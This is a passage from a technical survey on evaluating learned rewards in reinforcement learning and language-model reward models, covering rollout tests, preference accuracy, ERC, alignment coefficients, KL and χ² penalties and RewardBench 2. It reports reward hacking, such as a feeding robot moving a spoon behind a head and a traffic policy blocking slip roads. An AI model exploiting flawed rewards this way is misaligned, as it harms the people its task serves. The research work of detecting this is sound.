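False positives are harder to notice, because nothing looks amiss. The earlier example of an agent that can go to A, B or C shows how large the hidden error can be, if the three places have these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Learned value | 10 | 0 | 8 |

While A is reachable, an agent trained on the learned reward has a regret of 0. If something blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C and earns 0 instead of the 8 it could earn at B, so its regret is 8, the largest possible. More seeds or longer training in the original environment would not reveal the error, because every well-trained policy goes to A.

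Averaging returns can hide the problem even when the test includes the blocked case. If A is blocked in 5% of episodes, an agent trained on the true reward earns an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, and one trained on the learned reward earns 9.5. The second agent gets 96% of the expert's return even though it picks the worst option whenever A is blocked. Evaluators should therefore report the return for each condition separately.

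Randomness can expose a difference between rewards, just as a blocked path can. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which walks along the middle row. An evaluator who tests only under this condition cannot tell which of the two the algorithm has learned, and the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. Under Cliff, however, a fall from the middle row carries a penalty of 4, while a detour along the top row carries a penalty of 1. If the agent can slip, the detour becomes worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds roughly one in four (ignoring discounting and what happens after a fall), and the optimal policies for the two rewards then differ.

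The environment may also make success too easy, as in poker against a random opponent or tasks where the end of an episode reveals the goal.

### Judging a reward by its companion policy

AIRL, like GAIL, takes its reward from a classifier that keeps adjusting as the policy improves. Training therefore produces both a reward and a policy trained alongside it. Researchers may be tempted to report that policy's return because doing so takes no extra work.

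Gleave and colleagues compared companions with fresh policies in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They gave AIRL 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations and trained two versions of its reward, one that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train new policies on the finished rewards, for a million steps with each of nine seeds. They did this in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. The table shows the average true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

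| Reward used for training | Companion, original maze | Fresh policy, original maze | Fresh policy, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look about as good as the true reward when judged by the policies AIRL trained alongside them. New policies trained on them did several times worse, even in the maze where AIRL had learned the rewards. The comparison slightly favoured AIRL, because the researchers had picked the best of five AIRL runs by true return.

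A likely explanation is that the companion trained on a long series of changing rewards, while the evaluator has only the last one. By the end of training, the classifier was trained mostly on behaviour close to the expert's, so the final reward had to be right only there. A new policy starts by moving at random, in states where the final reward may be misleading, and may never reach the region where it is reliable. Gleave and colleagues similarly conclude that the rewards were reasonable on the companion's own transitions but not on those of a policy trained from scratch.

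The fresh policies probably did not fail because PPO is a poor optimiser for this task, since it did well on both the true reward and the reward learned from preferences. A correct reward can still be hard to learn from, but in a direct comparison of the rewards, both AIRL versions were also much further from the true reward than the preference-based one.

Silue and colleagues found a similar gap between companion and reward in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. AIRL's companion policies eventually became effective on the standard benchmarks, but its learned reward for MountainCar strongly favoured pushing to the right, and a new agent trained on that reward never learned to rock. They also warn that the amount of direct imitation that produces the best companion may not produce the best reward for a separate agent. A companion's return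 is therefore evidence about the imitation method, which may be enough if the team plans to use the companion itself and discard the reward.

### Rewards that latch on to the wrong cause

A learned reward can predict preferences well by using a feature that only correlates with what the person cares about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

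The researchers designed the experiment to make the reward easy to learn. They trained an expert on the true reward and added different amounts of noise to its actions to produce trajectories of varying quality. They used the true reward to label preferences between trajectories, and gave the learner 52,326 distinct comparisons and every feature needed to compute the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards, averaging over three seeds.

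| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
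| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the policy got more than twice the learned return of a policy that feeds the person almost every time, but its true return was negative. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy and the learned return would wrongly think that training had gone extremely well.

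In nearly all the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between their positions shrinks along with the distance. The learned reward relied on the signed difference. If the mouth is at 0, a spoon 20 cm in front has a signed difference of 20, a spoon 5 cm in front has 5, and a spoon 10 cm behind has −10. A reward that rises as the signed difference falls correctly scores the second position above the first, but it scores the third highest. The trained robot did move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

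In Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the policy folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward had correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but the fast spinning produced states unlike those in the comparisons, and the learned reward for these states was far too high. The reward model's inputs included joint angles and angular velocities, which Reacher's true reward doesn't depend on. Removing these inputs improved the policy drastically but raised accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly. The policy's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs that remained. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong link between validation error and policy quality, and some models with over 99% test accuracy still led to poor policies.

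### Defences and their costs

Retraining a policy from scratch fixes the companion problem, but it requires at least one full training run per reward. The evaluator must discard the companion policy's weights as well as its score, because a new policy that starts from those weights may never leave the region where the reward is reliable. Retraining does not help with the example of A, B and C, because a new policy in the same environment will find A just as the old one did.

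More seeds and a second optimiser reduce the risk of blaming the reward for a failed training run. Seed counts vary widely: Tien and colleagues used three, Chen and colleagues five, and Park 42. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes to train one PPO policy on a task in which a point moves along a line, and over four hours for five rewards with three seeds each. Using nine seeds and adding a second algorithm of similar speed would raise the total to about 25 hours, even though the task is one of the simplest. Two optimisers may also share a weakness, such as poor exploration, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence about the reward.

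Training a policy on the true reward with the same settings is a useful control. If that fails too, the test is uninformative about the learned reward. Even if it succeeds, an equivalent learned reward may still be harder to optimise. A learned reward can also be easier to optimise than the true one. In the second PointMaze maze, training on the preference-based reward gave a higher true return (−5.04) than training on the true reward (−6.59).

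Changing the environment addresses the false positives. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL and tested whether its rewards could train policies after the dynamics had changed. As *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the test, the experimenter changes either the agent's body or its surroundings, keeps the goal and the number of action dimensions, and trains a new policy on the old reward without new demonstrations.

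In the courier example, this can catch a learned reward that depends on the building's layout. Suppose an algorithm learns a reward of 0 for taking the lift, −0.5 for taking the stairs and 0 for walking from the corridor to the office. Each value is how far the action falls short of the best one in the original building. The learned reward ranks all policies there correctly, so rollouts in that building can't reveal a problem. If a renovation then makes the stairs lead straight to the office, the true returns are 10 for the stairs and 9.5 for the lift. A policy trained on the learned reward still takes the lift, with a regret of 0.5, because that reward reflects the old layout. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, describe this as a general weakness of classical IRL methods and test their own alternative on four simulated robots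 with changed dynamics.

One version of AIRL tries to avoid the problem by splitting the learned reward into a task part and a shaping part. Silue and colleagues explain that only the task part is meant to stay valid under new dynamics, and that learning it requires access to the next state, which some recorded data lack. An evaluator should therefore check which part a study used for retraining.

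Results on transfer do not always agree. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods in changed environments. Gleave and colleagues used the same maze task, but found that AIRL's rewards failed even before the wall was moved. The two teams used different optimisers, and implementations of AIRL are known to differ widely in quality, so neither result establishes how well the method transfers in general.

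A transfer test requires another environment with a known reward. It also requires new training runs on both the learned and the true reward, because a lower return after the change might only mean that the new task is harder. The test covers only the changes that someone thought to make. In the three-place example, blocking the way to B would leave the agent at A and the error hidden. Changing the starting states is often easier than changing the dynamics, and it revealed errors in every demonstration-based method in DERAIL's InitShift task, but it also tests only the changes that someone chose.

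Methods with nearly the same regret can also differ greatly in other errors. In one setting of the sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues found a regret of 0.168 for two methods whose mean squared reward errors were 18.6 and 4.8. A third method had a regret of 0.171, but its error in estimating the value of states was about 12 times that of the method with the 4.8 reward error. The first two methods estimate the reward and the new policy together, so this was not a test of a frozen reward.

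**Reporting the true and learned returns together**, for both the trained policy and the expert, helps to locate a fault. Tien and colleagues used this check to rule out poor optimisation. There are two informative patterns when the trained policy does worse than the expert by the true reward:

- If its learned return is higher than the expert's, the optimiser did its job and the learned reward is at fault.
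- If its learned return is lower than the expert's, the optimiser missed a better policy that is known to exist. The reward may be right or wrong, and the evaluator needs to train again before judging it.

Once an expert is available, comparing it with the trained policy under both the true and learned rewards requires only a second sum over the same episodes. Both policies must start from the same states, because shaping can shift the learned return by an amount that depends on the start state. Returns under two different learned rewards are not comparable, because each reward has its own arbitrary scale. Even if the trained policy matches the expert under both the true and learned rewards, the check does not test the learned reward in states that neither policy visits.

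### What the return does measure well

The true return of a policy newly trained on the learned reward is close to what a team cares about if the team will use the same training algorithm in the same environment. This measure doesn't penalise reward differences that don't matter there, such as next-state redistribution, but it heavily penalises a small error that changes an important decision.

Training a policy can also expose places where the learned reward is too high. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true reward in PointMaze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reached that spot, and the expert was even less likely to go there, so recorded runs from either would have shown little sign of the error. Policies trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, against −5.19 for policies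 trained on the true reward.

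## Testing the reward on recorded behaviour and held-out human choices

An evaluator can also test a learned reward without training a policy, by checking how well it predicts human choices or ranks recorded runs. Once the data exist, these tests take little computing time, and those that use human choices work even when no true reward is available. But they cover only the recorded behaviour, and an agent trained on the reward may behave quite differently.

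### Predicting held-out comparisons

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the choice formula given earlier with β = 1, and can be rewritten as

P(run 2 preferred to run 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₂ − G₁))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs under the learned reward. Only the difference between the returns matters.

The evaluator holds back some comparisons and computes two scores on them. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the run the person chose has the higher learned return. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The table shows three held-out comparisons, first with the original reward and then with that reward multiplied by ten.

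| Learned return of chosen run minus that of the other | Probability of the choice | Logarithm | Logarithm, reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −10.00 |
| Average | | −0.64 | −3.34 |

Accuracy is two out of three in both cases. The log-likelihood is slightly better than a coin toss (−0.69) for the original reward and far worse for the multiplied one, because the model now assigns a probability close to one to a wrong answer. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policies are best, so an evaluator who compares two rewards by log-likelihood should first fit a scale for each on separate data.

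Disagreement among people limits both scores. Suppose that 90% of people make the same choice on half of the pairs, and 60% do on the other half. A reward that always predicts the majority choice is right 75% of the time, and no reward can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree in (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 67% of cases, so a reward can be right more often than two people agree. If a is the agreement rate, the highest possible accuracy is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which is 79% here. An accuracy above this limit suggests that test data have leaked into training. If one person supplied all the labels, the evaluator needs to know how often that person gives the same answer twice.

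The ceiling also depends on which pairs are in the test, because people make more mistakes when two runs are close in value. A test set full of easy pairs therefore produces high accuracies, so accuracies on different test sets are not comparable. This also applies to RewardBench and other benchmarks for language models' reward models.

Leakage is easy to overlook when each run appears in many pairs. The experiments of Tien and colleagues use 52,326 comparisons, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form. If an evaluator split such a set at random by pair, nearly every run in the test pairs would also appear in training, and a model could do well by memorising a score for each run. Splitting by run prevents this because no run then appears in both training and test pairs.

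### Correlating the returns of whole episodes

In a benchmark with a known reward, the evaluator can skip the human choices and compare returns directly. Gleave and colleagues define episode return correlation (ERC) as the Pearson distance between the returns of two rewards over a set of recorded episodes:

ERC = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two lists of returns. Despite its name, ERC is a distance: it is 0 if the returns rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they move in opposite directions. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of learned against true returns, and ERC turns such a plot into a number.

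If the potential is zero where episodes end, potential shaping adds the same amount to the return of every episode that begins in the same state. It therefore does not affect ERC when all episodes start in one place. With several start states, however, shaping can push ERC towards 0 or 1 for any two rewards. Suppose the courier robot starts half of its runs at the depot and half at a loading bay. From either place, the true return is 10 for a direct lift ride and 9 for the stairs. An "opposite" reward swaps these returns. Shaping with a potential of 100 at the depot and 0 elsewhere subtracts 100 from the return of every run that starts at the depot.

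| Run | True | Opposite | True, depot potential 100 | Opposite, depot potential 100 | True, depot potential −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, lift | 10 | 9 | −90 | −91 | 110 |
| Depot, stairs | 9 | 10 | −91 | −90 | 109 |
| Loading bay, lift | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Loading bay, stairs | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The true and opposite rewards disagree about every choice, and their ERC is 1. When both are shaped in the same way, their ERC falls to 0.01, because the gap of about 100 between the two starting points is far larger than the difference between lift and stairs. The third and fifth columns are both shaped versions of the true reward and lead to the same behaviour, but their ERC is almost exactly 1. Larger potentials can bring these values arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

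If several runs begin in each start state, the evaluator can remove the effect by subtracting each state's average return before computing the correlation. This is harder when start states vary continuously. In the PointMass task, where a point moves along a line from a random position, Gleave and colleagues measured an ERC of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

The choice of episodes can matter as much as the shaping. Gleave and colleagues computed the ERC between several learned rewards and the true reward of the PointMaze task, using episodes from a random policy, episodes from an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also included Mirage, the reward they built to be wrong near a single spot behind the wall.

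| Reward | ERC, random runs | ERC, expert runs | ERC, mixture | True return of a fresh policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.240 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.803 | 0.722 | 0.964 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.035 | under 0.00001 | 0.166 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on Mirage performs far worse than one trained on the preference-based reward, yet on expert runs Mirage looks perfect and the preference-based reward looks mediocre. Only the mixture clearly shows the problem with Mirage, because the mixture's runs often get around the wall and then leave the expert's route.

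### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

ERC needs a true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that uses a person's ranking instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, to the person's preferences and to those implied by the reward and its discount:

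coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a self-driving car with a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. If so, the reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs formed by the three outcomes and the gamble, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

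Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one (here 2 × 5/6 − 1), so it adds no information to accuracy. The treatment of ties matters for rewards that are zero almost everywhere. If a reward is zero on every run and the person declares no ties, the formula becomes 0/0, and an evaluator should report that case separately. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. In tasks without an end, shaping is guaranteed not to change it only if the two options in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Pairing runs that start in the same state therefore avoids the problem that affects ERC.

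Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and used Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw two candidate rewards at a time and a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs, and picked the reward that better fitted the ranking. Each participant did this under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the coefficient for each reward, and with the coefficient plus a plot comparing the rankings. The researchers trained three kinds of learning agents on every reward to decide which choice was correct.

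| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The differences from the first column are statistically significant. Participants also took roughly half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The measured time also excludes ranking the runs. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger, so the study did not test the coefficient with inconsistent human judgements. Three of the 11 participants made no mistakes even without help.

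Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had labelled 148 pairs of clips, and participants could watch 15 of the pairs. All participants saw the returns that their current weights gave to each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward with five seeds. The average landing rate was 63% for participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% for the other five, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the second group's mean and standard error, so the comparison depends on very few people. The game's default reward led to a landing rate of 100%. Rewards fitted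 automatically to the 148 labels reached 50% with the usual Bradley–Terry training and 70% with a smoothed version of the coefficient as the training objective, but the difference was not significant.

### Robot recordings with mistakes in them

In robotics, many recent reward models estimate from camera images how much of a task the robot has completed. A change in estimated progress can then serve as a reward. Researchers often test these models by checking whether the estimate rises over time in successful demonstrations, but a model could pass by learning to estimate how long the robot has been working.

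Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a test set that includes setbacks. It contains 3,156 real episodes in which a robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a dropped object. In 263 episodes, the robot makes at least one mistake and then recovers. Wang and colleagues used these annotations to construct a target that rises steadily through each stage, falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards. They scored progress estimates by their average distance from this target and by their rank correlation with it.

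Suppose a robot picks up a bottle, drops it and picks it up again, and the target values at six successive moments are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An estimator that matches the target exactly has a rank correlation of 0.71 with time, while one that just counts seconds has a correlation of 1. If the evaluator measures rank correlation with the target instead, the exact estimator gets 1 and the one that counts seconds gets 0.71.

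The number of mistakes in the test set also affected the comparison between methods. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of turning their model's predicted distribution into a single estimate. One takes the median at each moment, while the other follows the peak closest to the previous estimate. The table gives the errors on a scale where the whole task counts as 1.

| Test set | Episodes with mistakes | Error, median | Error, nearest peak |
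|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.0604 | 0.0331 |

The parcel data alone would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer the second method. Even in the bottle data, mistakes take up a small share of the frames, so reporting the error during mistakes separately would be useful. Because all the episodes end in success, the test can't show whether a model scores a failing robot too highly. The rate at which progress falls during a mistake is also set by the dataset's convention rather than measured by annotators.

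### Why a good score can hide a dangerous reward

Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, with true returns of 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000. A learned reward gives every trajectory its correct return except the worst, which it scores at 1,001. The trajectories form 499,500 pairs, and the learned reward misranks only the 999 that include the worst trajectory. Its accuracy is 99.8%, its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.996, and its ERC is 0.05, but an optimiser that maximises the learned return picks the worst trajectory.

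A larger random test would barely help. One pair in 500 includes the misjudged trajectory, so a test with 300 random pairs would miss it about 55% of the time. A test with 10,000 pairs would contain around 20 errors, which an evaluator could easily mistake for label noise. Average scores weight every pair equally, but optimisation depends only on the top of the ranking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed the same problem in realistic simulators. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate motorway traffic. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the training reward is average speed. The two correlate well in ordinary traffic, but a policy trained on average speed learned to block the slip roads. Cars on the motorway then moved freely while those behind the blockage never got anywhere. Human drivers almost never do this, so recordings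 of normal traffic would not have exposed the fault.

### When low error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies how large the regret can be for a policy that is optimal under a learned reward whose average error on the data distribution is at most ε. The paper proves that if the data cover every state and action, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed ε above zero, there are data distributions on which a learned reward can meet this error bound and still lead to a policy with high regret.

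To see why the guarantee holds, suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, and every state–action pair makes up at least a share d of the data. If the average error is at most ε, the error on any single pair is at most ε/d, because a larger one would push the average above ε. The discounted errors over an episode then add up to at most ε/(d(1 − γ)), so the regret is at most twice that. With 1,000 equally common pairs and γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10. An average error of 0.00001 limits the regret to 0.2, but an average error of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 10.

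The negative result concerns a bad policy whose state–action pairs make up at most a share ε of the data. A learned reward could give all of those pairs the maximum of 1 and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be at most ε, yet the bad policy would be optimal for it. If an environment allows 1,000 bad policies with no state–action pairs in common, at least one of them must account for a thousandth of the data or less, however the team collects it. An average error of 0.001 therefore can't rule out that a bad policy is optimal for the learned reward. This is the worst case, and a particular learned reward may do much better.

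A common defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can persist even with this penalty. In the example of the 1,000 trajectories, suppose the reference policy picks one at random, for an average true return of 500.5. The usual penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy under this penalty picks each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(learned return/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 100, it picks the worst trajectory only 1% of the time, and its average true return is 892. If the learned reward scores the worst trajectory at 2,000 instead of 1,001, the accuracy on pairs is still 99.8%, but the best policy now picks that trajectory more than 99%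 of the time, and the average true return drops to about 5.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition under which a penalty does work. Let r be the correlation between the true and learned rewards on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations of the respective reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

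Here χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state–action pair to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. In the example with a top score of 1,001, r is 0.994. A policy that chooses at random among the 100 highest-scored trajectories makes each of them ten times more likely, so χ² is 9. Its learned gain is 1.56, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.24. The actual gain is 1.53. For a policy that always takes the top trajectory, χ² is 999 and the guaranteed minimum falls to −1.74, while the actual gain is −1.73.

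The guarantee has three limits:

- It applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a slightly tighter bound with the same restriction, and note that the correlation places no constraint at all on the true reward in places that the reference policy never visits.
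- Computing r requires the true reward. Outside a benchmark, the evaluator has to estimate it from human labels or assume a value.
- The penalty has to apply to the states and actions that the policy visits. Penalties in language-model training usually compare the probabilities of actions, which is equivalent if a whole answer counts as one action. In longer tasks, small changes in each action can add up to very different outcomes, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee.

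Their experiments show how much the type of penalty can matter. The table gives median true returns over five seeds. In the last row, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one for the learned reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
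| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the insulin task, the policy with the action penalty gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward. A team without a true reward could not choose the strength that way and might get worse results.

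Low test error is also informative if the team will use the reward only to choose among samples from the source that supplied the test data. Picking the best of ten samples makes any trajectory at most ten times as likely as in a single draw, so the average error on the chosen samples is at most ten times the average test error. In the example, best-of-ten selection returns the worst trajectory about 1% of the time.

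### Building a better test set

The most useful additions to a test set are runs from policies optimised on the learned reward, because they show the behaviour that training on it will produce. An evaluator can collect these runs at several stages of training and with several seeds, then have people compare them with ordinary runs from the same start states. This requires training a policy, which testing on recorded behaviour otherwise avoids, but even a short training run may reveal a fault. A substitute that needs no training is to sample many runs from an existing policy and have people judge those with the highest learned returns. If the team later adds the optimised runs to the reward's training data, it needs to generate new ones for the next test, because a policy trained on the corrected reward may exploit a different fault.

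Muslimani and colleagues suggest recording agents partly trained on different rewards as another source of variety. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients computed from 12 such runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. This is encouraging, but Hungry-Thirsty is a small grid, and 12 runs would be unlikely to cover the unusual behaviour possible in a larger environment.

The evaluator should report accuracy separately for the trajectories with the highest learned returns. In the example of the 1,000 trajectories, the top ten form 45 pairs, and the learned reward gets nine of them wrong because the top trajectory loses every comparison. Accuracy is 80% among these pairs, compared with 99.8% overall. People should judge the top trajectories without seeing their learned returns.

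The test report should also state how often annotators agreed, ideally separately for ordinary and high-scoring runs. If two people agree on only 60% of the pairs, the best possible accuracy is at most 72%, so a reward that scores 70% may be close to it. If they agree on 95%, the best possible accuracy could be as high as 97%, and a score of 70% would point to a serious fault in the reward.

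## Benchmarks for the reward models of language models

Rewards inferred from human choices are now most widely used to score the answers of language models. Such a reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it to preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, then train the language model to give answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, and a whole answer takes the place of a trajectory.

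Many teams use a reward model that someone else has published. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and needs no new human labels. To compare such reward models directly, a team would have to train a language model with each. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each of these training runs took two days on 16 GPUs, while running the benchmark on a typical reward model with eight billion parameters took about eight minutes. The benchmark is useful only if its score predicts how good the trained language model will be, and experiments have given conflicting results on how well it does.

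### How a benchmark item works

An item consists of a prompt, one answer labelled as the best, and one or more rejected answers. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as correct if the best answer gets the highest score. One item in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The best answer says that it is acute and scalene, while all three rejected answers call it obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

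| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acute scalene | Best | 2.1 |
| Obtuse, because 80° is more than 90° | Rejected | 2.6 |
| Obtuse, because 80° is the largest angle | Rejected | 1.4 |
| Obtuse, with no further reason | Rejected | 0.3 |

The reward model gets this item wrong, but it would get two out of three right if the benchmark split the same answers into pairs. Random scores get 25% of four-answer items right, compared with 50% of pairs. The format can also lower the scores of good models. A model that ranks the best answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time gets 90% of four-answer items right if its errors all fall on the same items, but only 70% if no item has more than one error.

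### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark of this type to be widely used. It has 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Little room for improvement remains, since the best two models score 93.6% and 93.1% in a comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

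Reward models that score high on RewardBench can score much lower on other benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench but 60.2% on RMB. InternLM2-7B-Reward did worse on RewardBench (87.6%) but better on RMB (67.1%). RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked them for overlap with 20 common language model tests. The last column of the table gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in their results.

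| Category | Items | Fault in the rejected answers | How the designers checked | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "use no letter u" | A program tested the rule | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote, then by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that calls for refusal | Written criteria, then by hand | 96.7 |
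| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | Reviewed the method, not each item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, where several answers are right | By hand | 81.2 |

Ties has its own scoring rule. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every right colour should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If red scores 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes both tests. If red scores 9.0 instead, the spread is 4.4 and the model fails the second test. It still ranks the colours correctly, but training on it would push a language model towards always saying red.

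The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so one item in precise instruction following counts three times as much as one in Focus. The top two models average 84.1% and 82.1%. Because some categories have so few items, sampling error alone is about one point for each average, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from about 93% to 73.1%. The two scores also agree less closely for published models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which they suggest may be because developers tuned published models to the older benchmark.

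These results are from 2025 and do not cover the language models of 2026, but RewardBench 2 and the leading Skywork family are still in use. *Rufus-Air* uses a reward model that is related to the leader but scores lower, at 78.4%.

### Selecting answers and training on the scores

A reward model can improve a language model's answers without any training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in this way. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers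 that it mattered little which answer was selected. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong model on tasks of this difficulty.

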